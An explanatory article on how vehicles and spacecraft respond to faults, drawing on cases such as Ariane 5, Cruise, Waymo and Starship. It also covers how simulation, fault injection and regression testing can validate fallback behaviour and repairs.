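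After liftoff, shutting down the engines doesn't stop the rocket. Suppose a rocket at an altitude of 60 kilometres is climbing at 1,000 m/s and moving horizontally at 1,500 m/s. If its engines shut down, and we ignore air resistance, it keeps flying for about four minutes and lands about 380 kilometres further on. A hovering booster can stay in one place only until its fuel runs out.

Flying on is therefore often the best response. Rockets with several engines can lose one late in the ascent and still reach orbit, and United Launch Alliance's Vulcan has kept flying after its solid boosters lost nozzles. If the rocket can't fly on, the remaining choices are to divert, pull the crew clear or destroy the vehicle.

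Destroying a launch vehicle protects the people below only if the debris misses them. When Starship's upper stage caught fire and exploded on the rocket's seventh flight, in January 2025, a pilot flying from Miami to Santo Domingo filmed the debris from the cockpit at 37,000 feet. ProPublica reports that the US aviation regulator had drawn up no-fly zones that it could activate if the rocket exploded. A breakup at high altitude can scatter debris across airspace that other aircraft are using, so the best moment to end a flight depends on both the fault and where the pieces will fall.

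### Ariane 5 and the identical spare

A spare channel is useful only if it survives the fault that disabled the main one. The main danger is a common-cause failure, like those that dominated the abort-trigger calculation. Engineers often estimate the risk for a pair of units with a number called β (beta), the share of one unit's failures that also disable the other:

chance of losing both ≈ β × p + (1 − β)² × p²

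where p is the chance that one unit fails during the flight. If p is one in 10,000 and the units fail independently, β is zero and the chance of losing both is one in 100 million. If β is just 10%, the chance rises to about one in 100,000, a thousand times higher.

β can be close to 1 for a programming mistake, because identical processors often run the same program. Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, writes in *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (2022) that a software failure would normally affect every processor in the same way at the same time.

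Europe lost the first Ariane 5 this way on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two identical units that measured its attitude and motion, one active and one in reserve. The official inquiry found this sequence:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, the older rocket for which engineers had written the units' software.
2. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, a number related to that speed became too large for the program to convert into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767.
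3. The reserve unit detected the error and shut down, as its designers had specified.
4. Less than a tenth of a second later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, and the main computer treated it as a measurement of the rocket's attitude.
6. The computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct an error that didn't exist. The rocket turned sharply into the oncoming air, began to break up and destroyed itself.

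Both units on Ariane 5 detected the error immediately and shut down, as their specification required. This was the wrong response because its designers had assumed that any such error would come from a random hardware failure. Shutting down the broken unit and relying on the other would then have been sensible, but the hardware in both units was healthy. The failed conversion belonged to a routine that aligned the units before launch and had no purpose after liftoff. The inquiry concluded that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of attitude.

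### What a restart can cure

Restarting the units would not have saved Ariane 5 either, because the same speed would have caused the same error again. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop examined how often a restart would help. She and two NASA teams collected 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which unexpected software behavior led to deaths, a lost vehicle, a narrow escape or some other serious disruption. About 90% of them involved aircraft, spacecraft, rockets or missiles.

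| How the software failed | Incidents | A restart would have cleared it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 47 (85%) | 1 |
| No output, or a long delay | 8 (15%) | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 4 (7%) |

A watchdog timer normally detects only silent failures, since a program that keeps sending wrong commands can also keep resetting the countdown. None of the eight silent failures occurred on a rocket in flight. Prokop classifies Ariane 5 as a wrong-output failure, which makes sense because the main computer kept receiving data and acting on it.

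The four incidents that a restart could have cleared are even less encouraging, because none of them happened in flight. They were the Space Shuttle's cancelled first launch attempt, the failure of a Patriot missile battery, the North American power cut of 2003 and Facebook's outage of 2021. The Patriot battery's clock calculation contained a small rounding error that accumulated the longer the system ran, and a restart would have set it back to zero. Most software mistakes don't accumulate like this, so after a restart they return as soon as the same conditions do.

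A restart can also cause a failure. In 2019, computer restarts shut down the engine of Beresheet, an Israeli lunar lander, during its descent, and it crashed.

The 7% figure probably makes restarts look worse than they are. When a watchdog restarts a frozen computer and the flight continues normally, nobody records a serious incident, so Prokop's list leaves out these successes. The judgement about each incident was also subjective. The third Kairos rocket is a counterexample, since its communication link was recovering from a reset when the safety system ended the flight. The study is still strong evidence against making a restart the only response to a dangerous software fault during a critical manoeuvre.

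It is also evidence against relying on identical backups, though less direct, because Prokop didn't determine how many of the incidents disabled several computers at once. She found that 85% of the errors began in the program, its stored data or an operator's command, all of which identical computers usually share. The other 15% began with unexpected sensor readings, and an identical backup might help with some of those if it had its own sensor.

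In 40% of the incidents, adding code could have prevented the problem. Every computer running a copy of the same program would be missing that code too.

### When the fault response does the damage

NASA lost contact with Lunar Trailblazer, a $72 million probe meant to map water on the Moon, a day after its launch on 26 February 2025. A NASA review panel blamed the loss on software that had pointed the probe's solar panels 180 degrees away from the Sun, together with "many erroneous on-board fault management actions", according to NPR's *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026), which is based on the panel's report.

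Lunar Trailblazer held its solar panels pointing directly away from the Sun, which was worse than not controlling them at all. The power from a flat solar panel depends on the cosine of the angle between the direction it faces and the Sun, so it produces full power at 0 degrees, half at 60 degrees and none beyond 90. A randomly tumbling spacecraft with cells on one side of its panels would receive about a quarter of full power on average, while Lunar Trailblazer would have received almost none.

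According to NPR, mission managers might have been able to correct the pointing, but other software problems made this difficult at first and eventually impossible. The panel also found that Lockheed Martin, which built the probe, had not properly tested the pointing software before launch. NPR doesn't list the individual fault responses, so we can't tell which did the most harm.

A spacecraft that still has power can wait much longer for help. After NASA's two Escapade probes left for Mars in November 2025, controllers expected to hear from them within three hours but heard nothing for six. The probes were fine, but the ground antennas had been pointing in slightly the wrong direction.

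NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) recommends a safe mode, in which a reduced set of software restores power and communication or saves fuel. This mode works only if it doesn't depend on the function that has failed. The InnoCube satellite, described earlier, met this condition because it could generate power while tumbling with its controls idle.

### Cruise and the pull-over

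For a car, pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the road. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled over when it should have stayed where it was:

1. A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.
2. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, and she was trapped underneath when it stopped.
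3. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car.
4. For that kind of collision, the programmed response was to pull over out of traffic.
5. The car drove about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph (11 km/h), dragging the woman, before it stopped again.

She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responded after a collision.

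The software had detected the collision, and pulling over would have been reasonable after a scrape with another car. But the manoeuvre assumes that nobody is under the car or in its way, and the software couldn't establish this. The choice can be written as a comparison:

move only if (chance that someone is trapped) × (harm from moving) < (harm from staying)

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when the chance that somebody is trapped is below one in 10,000. The chance is far higher after any collision that might have involved a pedestrian, so the car should stay still until its sensors or a person can confirm that nobody is trapped.

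A car may still need to move after a crash. If it is burning or stopped in fast traffic, staying may be more dangerous, which increases the right-hand side of the comparison. Even then, the car needs good evidence that the space underneath and around it is clear. Its classification of the collision is weak evidence, because misclassifying the collision changes the response without making the space any safer.

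### A whole fleet asks for help at once

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem two years later, when too many stayed still. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at one point and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that cars froze mid-ride and that videos showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

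Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how its cars responded when a blackout left traffic signals dark. The cars recognised the dark signals, which they normally treat as four-way stops, but at some of them a car asked for confirmation that its planned action was safe. The blackout caused a sudden rise in these requests and a backlog, so some cars waited longer for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo's cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which shows that the basic rule often worked, but that count doesn't show how long the delayed cars blocked the road.

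A service that copes easily on ordinary days can fail within minutes, because even a small shortage of staff can produce long waits. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars normally send 10. If a blackout raises this to 90, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes for an answer.

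This was also a common-cause problem, although no equipment on the cars had broken. If each car independently had a 1% chance of needing help at any moment, half the fleet would almost never need help at once. But the same power cut triggered the requests, so they were not independent. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem, because the car's response would have looked cautious and fairly sensible.

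Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. A remote worker who answers requests in the order they arrive might spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front does.

As the blackout continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo later began updating its software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. This should reduce unnecessary requests, but it also removes some human checks. If the cars share a mistaken rule about dark signals, many could make the same mistake at once.

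### Starship Flight 15

On 13 November 2026, SpaceX tried to catch both stages of Starship with the arms of its launch tower in Texas. The upper stage succeeded a day later, but the first-stage booster had diverted and been lost. SpaceX's spokesman Dan Huot described most of the sequence in Malik (2026), *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' landing catch after launch*:

1. All 33 of the booster's engines fired during the ascent.
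2. After the stages separated, 32 engines lit for the burn that sends the booster back towards the launch site.
3. Late in the unpowered flight that followed, the booster detected a guidance, navigation and control problem and cancelled the catch, which had initially been approved.
4. It flew to a landing zone offshore, hovered and shut down its engines.
5. Its flight termination system triggered, and it exploded just above the water about six and a half minutes after liftoff.

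The guidance problem seems to have started with a low-fuel alarm. International Business Times' *SpaceX Catches Starship With Chopsticks for First Time After 14 Orbits* reports that the alarm appears to have ended the burn towards the launch site early, and that the booster was not where it needed to be for the catch. Elon Musk said that the booster had been slightly low on fuel. This account comes from SpaceX within days of the flight, when the company was still investigating what had caused the alarm.

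Huot's timing fits this explanation better than it fits Malik's own suggestion that the problem appeared during the landing burn, because a booster that stopped its return burn early would already have been off course while coasting.

SpaceX lost the booster in the diversion but protected the launch pad. Suppose a failed catch would cost five times as much as losing the booster alone. Diverting is then cheaper once the chance of a failed catch exceeds 20%, even before counting danger to people.

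Before its first attempt to catch a booster, in October 2024, SpaceX said that the booster would head for the Gulf by default. It would return to the tower only if the flight director sent a command and automatic checks of the booster and tower passed. A missing command or a failed check would therefore lead to the safer path without anyone having to act.

Diverting still requires working engines. Quartz (2026) reported that the booster on Starship's May 2026 flight could not complete the burns it needed for a controlled landing in the water. The same default path was of little use because the booster couldn't steer along it.

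### Choosing a fallback that will still work

Starship's default is a good model for manoeuvres that a vehicle can decline. The vehicle should take the riskier action only if it has positive evidence that doing so is safe, and otherwise take the safer one. After a collision, a car should stay still unless it can establish that moving is safe. At a dark traffic signal, it should ask for help before it enters the junction, and it needs another plan if no answer arrives in time. A car travelling at 10 m/s reaches a junction 60 metres away in six seconds. If an answer usually takes 20 seconds, the car should immediately start looking for a place to wait.

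Engineers can write down what each fallback assumes and have the software check those assumptions right before it uses the fallback. For a pull-over, the list might include working steering, a gap in the traffic and nobody under the car. The check needs information that doesn't come from the part that failed. Cruise's software distinguished between kinds of collision, but one wrong classification was enough to make it choose the wrong response.

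A backup program should differ from the main one in its requirements and its tests. Prokop found no incident that began with a programming language, compiler or operating system, so changing only those would probably achieve little. If a second team had written the software for Ariane 5's reserve unit in another language but used the same Ariane 4 speeds, that team could easily have made the same mistake. Even using different teams calls for caution, because separately written programs failed together in the Knight and Leveson experiment.

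NASA also advises making the backup simpler than the main program. A rocket's backup might only hold a steady attitude and keep the engines running, without calculating the most efficient path to orbit. Deciding when to use the backup is difficult because, if the two programs disagree about the rocket's attitude by 2 degrees, that alone doesn't show which is wrong. A third measurement can settle it, or engineers can give the backup control only when the main program breaks a simple limit, such as a maximum turning rate. Engineers need to choose that limit as carefully as the switching condition for a learned controller.

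NASA requires spacecraft that carry people to tolerate at least one software error without using emergency systems, so a capsule's escape system can't be the only protection against a programming mistake. The rule is sensible because the escape system relies on software too. When a Falcon 9 rocket failed during a cargo flight in 2015, the Dragon capsule might have survived if its parachutes had opened, but its software did not accept the command to open them after the failure.

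Tests based only on written requirements can easily miss an omitted requirement like that one. Prokop recommends also running the real hardware through abnormal situations and unexpected inputs. For a fallback, this means starting the test after the fault has happened, with only the sensors, power and fuel the vehicle would have left.

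## How well do simulation and injected faults predict real failures?

Engineers can't destroy large numbers of vehicles to test their fallbacks, so they run most of these tests in simulation. They often add faults on purpose, a method called fault injection. A simulation can reproduce a failure only if the model includes its cause. For example, a simulator that left out static electricity would probably not have reproduced the third Kairos rocket's failure.

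### What each kind of simulation leaves out

| Method | What engineers run | Faults it can reveal | Faults it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | New software on recorded sensor data | Objects that the new version misses | Anything that depends on how other drivers react |
| Scenario simulation | Driving software among simulated road users | Bad plans, and weak or late fault responses | Sensor errors, if the software receives perfect object positions |
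| Generated sensor data | The whole driving system on artificial images and laser scans | Perception errors in staged glare, rain or darkness | Sensor defects that nobody has modelled |
| Monte Carlo flight simulation | Thousands of launches with random wind, thrust and sensor errors | Harmful combinations of ordinary variations | Wrong equations, and values outside the chosen ranges |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Real onboard computers connected to a simulated vehicle | Late outputs, resets and mismatched messages | Faults in any equipment that the simulator imitates |

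Log replay uses real data, but the recorded traffic can't respond to the new software. Suppose a recorded car was driving at 15 m/s with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. If the new software brakes at 5 m/s² where the old software didn't, the recorded follower hits it after 2.8 seconds. This crash is an artefact of the method, because a real driver would probably have braked. According to Hobbs and colleagues, spacecraft tests often have the same weakness. Engineers feed the software pre-recorded data, so they can't see how its decisions would have changed the vehicle's later motion.

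Generated sensor data usually comes from video-game graphics software. *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues, 2023) describes two free simulators of this kind, CARLA and AirSim, and notes that realistic vehicle dynamics still need dedicated tests of the software and hardware. A newer option is a learned world model, a neural network trained on recorded drives to generate what the sensors would detect next. Its images can look more natural than hand-built scenes, but its physics is not explicitly written down, and recorded drives contain few failing brakes or frozen cameras. Engineers can check whether the model reproduces a brake fault by measuring the generated car's stopping distance. A car limited to braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the generated car stops in 25 metres, as a healthy one would at 8 m/s², the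 model has not reproduced the fault.

Monte Carlo flight simulation is good at finding unlucky combinations, given enough runs. If strong wind and low thrust each occur on 1% of flights and are independent, they occur together on one flight in 10,000 on average, so a set of 1,000 simulated flights has only about a 10% chance of including the combination. More runs would raise that chance, but they wouldn't correct an error in the predicted thrust. For the first Kairos rocket, the simulations would have varied thrust randomly around Space One's prediction, which was wrong.

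### Making rare events common

Most simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation, then gives each one less weight in the result.

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one encounter in 10,000, and the software being tested crashes in 10% of those cases. The true crash rate is one in 100,000 encounters, so an ordinary simulation of 1,000 encounters will almost certainly contain no crashes. Engineers can instead make the car ahead brake hard in half the encounters and multiply each resulting crash by a weight:

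weight = (real probability) / (simulated probability) = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

Out of 1,000 encounters, about 500 now involve hard braking and 50 end in a crash. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. An ordinary simulation would need about 5.3 million encounters for an equally precise estimate.

The real-world probability of hard braking, taken here as 0.0001, has to come from outside the simulation. If drivers actually brake hard once in 2,000 encounters, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and running more simulations won't correct the error.

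Each of the other 500 encounters has a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would overwhelm the rest of the calculation. Even if none of them ends in a crash, the zero-failure rule allows a crash rate of up to 0.6% in ordinary encounters, 600 times the estimated total. Engineers therefore need separate evidence that the software is safe when nothing unusual happens.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations. The surrounding vehicles start from patterns in real driving data, and a network learns when one of them should do something hazardous. Such a network is hard to train by the usual methods because almost nothing goes wrong in the data. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, the team removed long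 stretches where everyone behaves as expected and kept the moments that demand action, such as a driver running a red light.

Feng and colleagues report that their simulated traffic makes safety evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At that rate, the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. The team also drove a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. This tests the car's steering and brakes, but not whether its sensors would detect a real vehicle, because simulated vehicles reflect no light or radar.

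Feng and colleagues describe the method as unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same crash rate as a much longer simulation with ordinary traffic. Whether that rate matches the crash rate on the road depends on the driving data. A manoeuvre that people make once in 100 million miles may not appear in the data, in which case nobody can give it the right weight. The method also makes the traffic dangerous but doesn't introduce faults in the car. To evaluate fault responses in the same way, engineers would need to know how often cameras freeze and controllers fail, and in which situations.

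### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure, which helps engineers decide what to fix first. It doesn't estimate a crash rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a program that controls the disturbances in a simulation step by step. Reinforcement learning rewards the program for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances. The program doesn't need information about how the tested system works inside.

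Suppose that at each step a pedestrian walks normally with 90% probability, hesitates with 9% and runs with 1%. Hesitating twice in a row has a probability of 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0081, while running once and then walking normally has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If both sequences cause a crash, the search would rank the second one higher, even though it contains the rarest single event.

Lee used the method to find the most likely near-collisions between aircraft fitted with a prototype collision-avoidance system. A variant looks for failures that occur in only one of two systems, so engineers can check whether a software update has introduced a new weakness. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the idea to cars. A search based on deep neural networks was more efficient than an earlier search method and found failures that were more likely to occur, but the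 simulated sensors and pedestrians still needed to be more realistic.

These searches can waste effort on crashes from which engineers learn very little. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the original method tended to produce failures that the car couldn't avoid, and to rediscover the same few types. If a pedestrian runs into the side of a stationary car, for example, no braking software could have prevented the collision. After they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found more failures, of more varied kinds. Failures may still remain when a search stops finding them.

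### DriveFI

The methods described so far mostly disturb the world around the vehicle. DriveFI, a tool from the University of Illinois and the chip maker NVIDIA, instead corrupts the driving software's own data. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) applies it to the driving systems NVIDIA DriveAV and Baidu Apollo in simulated freeway and city drives.

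Jha and colleagues first injected random faults into DriveAV, flipping bits in the graphics processor's calculations in 2,400 tests. About 1.9% of the flips changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering, and none caused a hazard. Another 7.35% made the software crash or freeze. The researchers expect a backup system to handle these cases, but they didn't test one.

Next, they corrupted the software's outputs directly, for example by deleting an obstacle or setting the throttle to maximum. Random faults lasting a single camera frame were also harmless. The software received new sensor data 7.5 times a second, so it usually replaced the wrong value within 133 milliseconds, before the car had moved far off its plan.

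To find the rare moments when one bad frame is enough, Jha and colleagues used the same kind of safety margin as in the earlier braking examples, the distance the car can travel without a collision minus its stopping distance. The search had four steps:

1. Run each drive without faults and record the software's data in every frame.
2. For each frame and each of 41 types of fault, use a statistical model called a Bayesian network to predict the car's motion one frame later.
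3. Recalculate the margin, and list the fault if the margin was positive before and is zero or negative afterwards.
4. Run a full simulation of the listed faults only.

The search covered three city drives with Apollo, of 2,400 frames each, and listed 561 faults. In full simulation, 460 of them (82%) were hazardous, meaning that the car came within a metre of the nearest obstacle in its path or drifted at least 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames. In those frames, a pedestrian had typically just entered the software's list of objects or the car had just begun to brake. If the fault deleted the pedestrian or made the car accelerate at that moment, the car couldn't recover in time. The search found no dangerous faults in a drive where all the other vehicles stayed in another lane.

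Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690, comparing less than 4 hours of searching with the 615 days needed to simulate every fault. The 4 hours exclude the 54 hours needed to simulate the listed faults, but the 615 days appear to cover only one drive, while the search covered three. Correcting for both gives a speed-up of about 760, which is still excellent.

The contrast with random testing is less clear. Jha and colleagues report that about 5,000 random experiments found no hazards. But each city drive had 41 × 2,400 = 98,400 possible faults, so the 460 hazards across the drives were only about one in 640 faults. If all 5,000 random tests had drawn on the same faults, they should have found about eight hazards. Many of the random tests used DriveAV, which, unlike Apollo, has a separate network that detects free road space and can protect the car when the software loses track of an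 obstacle. The comparison is useful to designers because it shows which safeguard made a difference.

It is also unclear how many hazardous faults the search missed. Engineers could estimate the number by simulating a random sample of the faults it rejected. If all the faults in a sample of 3,000 proved harmless, the upper bound from the zero-failure rule would still be about 295 missed hazards among the roughly 295,000 faults in the three drives.

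Longer faults are more dangerous. When Jha and colleagues corrupted DriveAV's throttle command for 30 frames, about four seconds, the car compensated by braking. Apollo couldn't compensate for an equally long fault that began too close to where the car had to stop. Tests with single-frame faults are therefore weak evidence of how a car will respond to a sensor that stays broken.

Injected faults can also expose ordinary programming mistakes. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, describe feeding robots and driving software a mix of valid and invalid inputs, such as infinite numbers, outdated measurements and a clock that runs backwards. They report that this commonly found defects that extensive field testing had missed, including places where the design needed a backup and had none. They give no counts, so how common such defects are is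 hard to judge. But their claim is believable, because a test car can cover thousands of miles without its clock running backwards.

### Comparing ground tests with flight

All of DriveFI's hazards happened in a simulator, and nobody reproduced them on a road. Hobbs and colleagues compared their simulations with a real flight. After their small satellite flew with its learned pointing network, they reran three kinds of ground test from the satellite's actual starting conditions: a simple simulation, a test that used the flight processor, and a test that added the attitude-control hardware.

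All three closely matched the flight. Attitude usually differed by less than 5 degrees, which is small compared with the mission's 30-degree pointing limit. The largest differences came as the satellite settled after a big turn. Settling time was also the most visible difference between InnoCube, the Würzburg satellite described earlier, and its simulation. Two satellites are a small sample, but they suggest that simulations are least accurate during the sudden manoeuvres that a fault response often needs.

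Hobbs and colleagues conclude that ground tests can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. Their data support this for a healthy satellite whose starting conditions are known. They acknowledge that nobody can know those conditions precisely before a flight, so tests done in advance can predict only trends and likely ranges. They had not yet injected sensor or actuator faults into their hardware tests.

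Shortened tests can miss faults that only take effect later in a mission, as happened with Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying crews to the International Space Station. On its first flight, an uncrewed one in December 2019, the capsule set its clock about 11 hours wrong because it took the wrong time from its rocket. After separation, its software behaved as if the mission had reached a different stage, and the capsule used too much propellant to reach the station. Boeing had tested the mission software in separate pieces and ended the test with the rocket at the point where the capsule separated. The wrong time had no effect until after that point, so a longer test would probably have exposed it.

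While Starliner was in orbit, engineers found a second error, which could have made its discarded service module bump into the capsule. Boeing had tested this part of the software with an emulator, a program that imitated the thruster controller, but it didn't match the real controller closely enough to reveal the mistake. Both errors were in the connections between systems, so each system could still pass its own tests.

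Tests on real hardware can mislead too. SpaceX concluded that the upper stage it lost on Starship's seventh flight had probably vibrated several times more strongly than in ground tests. The vibration strained the propulsion hardware, and leaking propellant caught fire.

Resonance can turn a small difference between test and flight into a large one. Suppose an engine shakes a pipe that has 2% of the damping needed to stop it oscillating. At 90% of its natural frequency, the pipe moves about 5 times as far as it would under a steady force of the same size. At exactly its natural frequency, it moves 25 times as far. A 10% error in one frequency could therefore mean that a ground test moves the pipe only a fifth as much as in flight. These are textbook figures, not SpaceX's. A fault-injection test of the flight software would not have found this problem, because the fault was in the loads on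 the pipes.

### A robotaxi and an imaginary driver

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video. The Waymo was going 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly in front of it.

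Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) said that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It also said that, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, and it presented the difference as evidence that Waymo's system improves safety. The post doesn't include the model's inputs or calculations, and the NTSB's account gives no impact speed.

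The claim is plausible as a statement about reaction time. If the car and the modelled human both braked at 8 m/s², the two impact speeds imply that the human started braking about a quarter of a second later. The model can't be used to judge whether 17 mph was a sensible speed, which is the bigger question.

Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues had explained this limit four years earlier in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They modelled a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. They divide safe driving into conflict avoidance, which includes keeping to a suitable speed when something blocks the view, and collision avoidance, which is emergency braking or steering once a conflict arises. The model covers only collision avoidance, so until the emergency begins, the modelled human drives exactly as the robotaxi did. If a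 robotaxi approached a school at 40 mph, Waymo would compare it with a human who also approached at 40 mph.

Within that limit, the model is a demanding benchmark because it is always attentive, which no real driver is. Scanlon and colleagues applied it to 16 dangerous situations reconstructed from fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, Waymo's system prevented 12 of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the modelled human prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The difference of two crashes is modest, though Waymo's system did better on injury risk in every case.

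Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so we can estimate the effect of speed in Santa Monica. Waymo's car had room to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 17² − 6² = 253. Stopping completely from 15 mph, the speed limit of the zone it had just left, takes less room, since 15² = 225. With the same braking and the girl appearing at the same distance, a car traveling at 15 mph would therefore have stopped before reaching her. It would also have arrived slightly later, when she might have been somewhere else, so we can't tell what would have happened, but driving 2 mph slower could have mattered as much as fast reactions.

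Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, makes the same objection in general terms. He argues that a robotaxi should be compared with a careful, competent driver, who would slow down before a child comes into view because children stepping out between cars is normal at school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

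NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It plans to examine whether the car was cautious enough for a school zone. A model could help answer that if it included the speeds at which careful drivers pass the same school at the same time of day, which researchers could measure from the roadside. The comparison would then cover the driving before an emergency as well as the reaction to it.

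### Validating a simulator for faults nobody has seen

Engineers can test a simulator on failures that its builders haven't seen, although they can't compare it with a failure that has never happened. One team could use the simulator to predict how a car will respond to limited brakes or a frozen camera, and another team could then create those faults in a real car on a closed track. Each prediction should include a range, such as a 95% range for stopping distance. If the real distance falls outside that range in four out of ten tests, the simulator's ranges almost certainly understate its error, because accurate ranges would produce that many misses in only about one of every 1,000 sets of ten tests.

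Past accidents can serve the same purpose if the people running the simulator know only what the designers knew before the accident. This is hard to arrange for famous failures like Starliner's, but companies have records of many obscure ones. Even if the simulator reproduced every failure in a test of ten past failures, it could still miss up to 26% of similar ones.

Engineers can inject the effects of a fault without knowing its cause. A signal can go wrong for many reasons but in far fewer ways: it can be missing, late, frozen, noisy, offset or meaningless. Testers did not need to foresee static electricity to interrupt the Kairos safety link for 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds and observe the system's response. Similarly, a tester could have sent meaningless attitude data to Ariane 5's main computer without knowing why the navigation units might produce it.

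Simultaneous faults are hard to test because there are so many combinations. A vehicle with 50 signals and six kinds of error per signal has 300 single faults to test at each moment, but 44,100 pairs and about 4.2 million triples. A short circuit can corrupt dozens of signals at once. Since engineers can't test every combination, they should start with signals that share a power supply, a cable or a program, because those are most likely to fail together.

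## How can anyone tell that a repair worked?

A fault that has already caused a failure is easier to test for than one nobody has seen, because engineers know at least one situation that triggers it. They can recreate that situation and check whether the repaired vehicle responds correctly. But passing this test doesn't rule out a second cause of the same failure, or new problems that the repair has caused elsewhere.

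### From discovery to renewed operation

A careful repair goes through five stages:

1. Somebody notices the failure, through the company's own monitoring or a complaint.
2. Engineers diagnose the cause and reproduce the failure with the old version.
3. They change the software, the hardware or the operating rules.
4. They repeat the test that failed, then run regression tests, which check that everything that worked before still works.
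5. They return the vehicles to service, often a few at a time, and watch for the failure.

A test is evidence of a repair only if the old version fails it, so engineers have to reproduce the failure. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 50. Without any repair, a test with ten buses would still show no violations about 82% of the time.

Regression testing is especially hard for a neural network, because the same weights contribute to many different decisions. A hypothetical network adds up one weight for each feature it detects and drives on if the total is above zero. Its developers retrain it on a single example, a school bus it should have waited for.

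| Feature | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle stopped ahead | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Flashing lights | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Stop arm extended | −0.1 | −0.35 |

The school bus has all three features, so training lowers all three weights equally. The total for the bus falls from 0.3 to −0.45, so the car now waits. But a broken-down lorry with its hazard lights on has the top two features, so its total also falls, from 0.4 to −0.1. A car that used to drive round the lorry now waits behind it, although the retraining data contained no lorries.

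The developers could prevent this by adding lorries to the data, but only if they thought to do so. Most internal features in a real network have no names, so nobody can list every situation that shares features with a school bus. The regression tests therefore have to cover a lot of driving that seems unrelated to the repair.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Changing one part of a system can also disturb a part that worked before. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out, then drove around the front of it. According to NHTSA, the car passed close to students getting off. The regulator opened an investigation the next month.

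Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's diagnosis. Its cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the older feature made the car drive on.

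This shows that testing only the changed part isn't enough, because the new predictions could have been more accurate on average and still have caused the violations. It isn't direct evidence about retraining, since Waymo doesn't say whether the change involved retraining a network.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known violation caused by the defect, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
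| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an urgent software update |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the update on all affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
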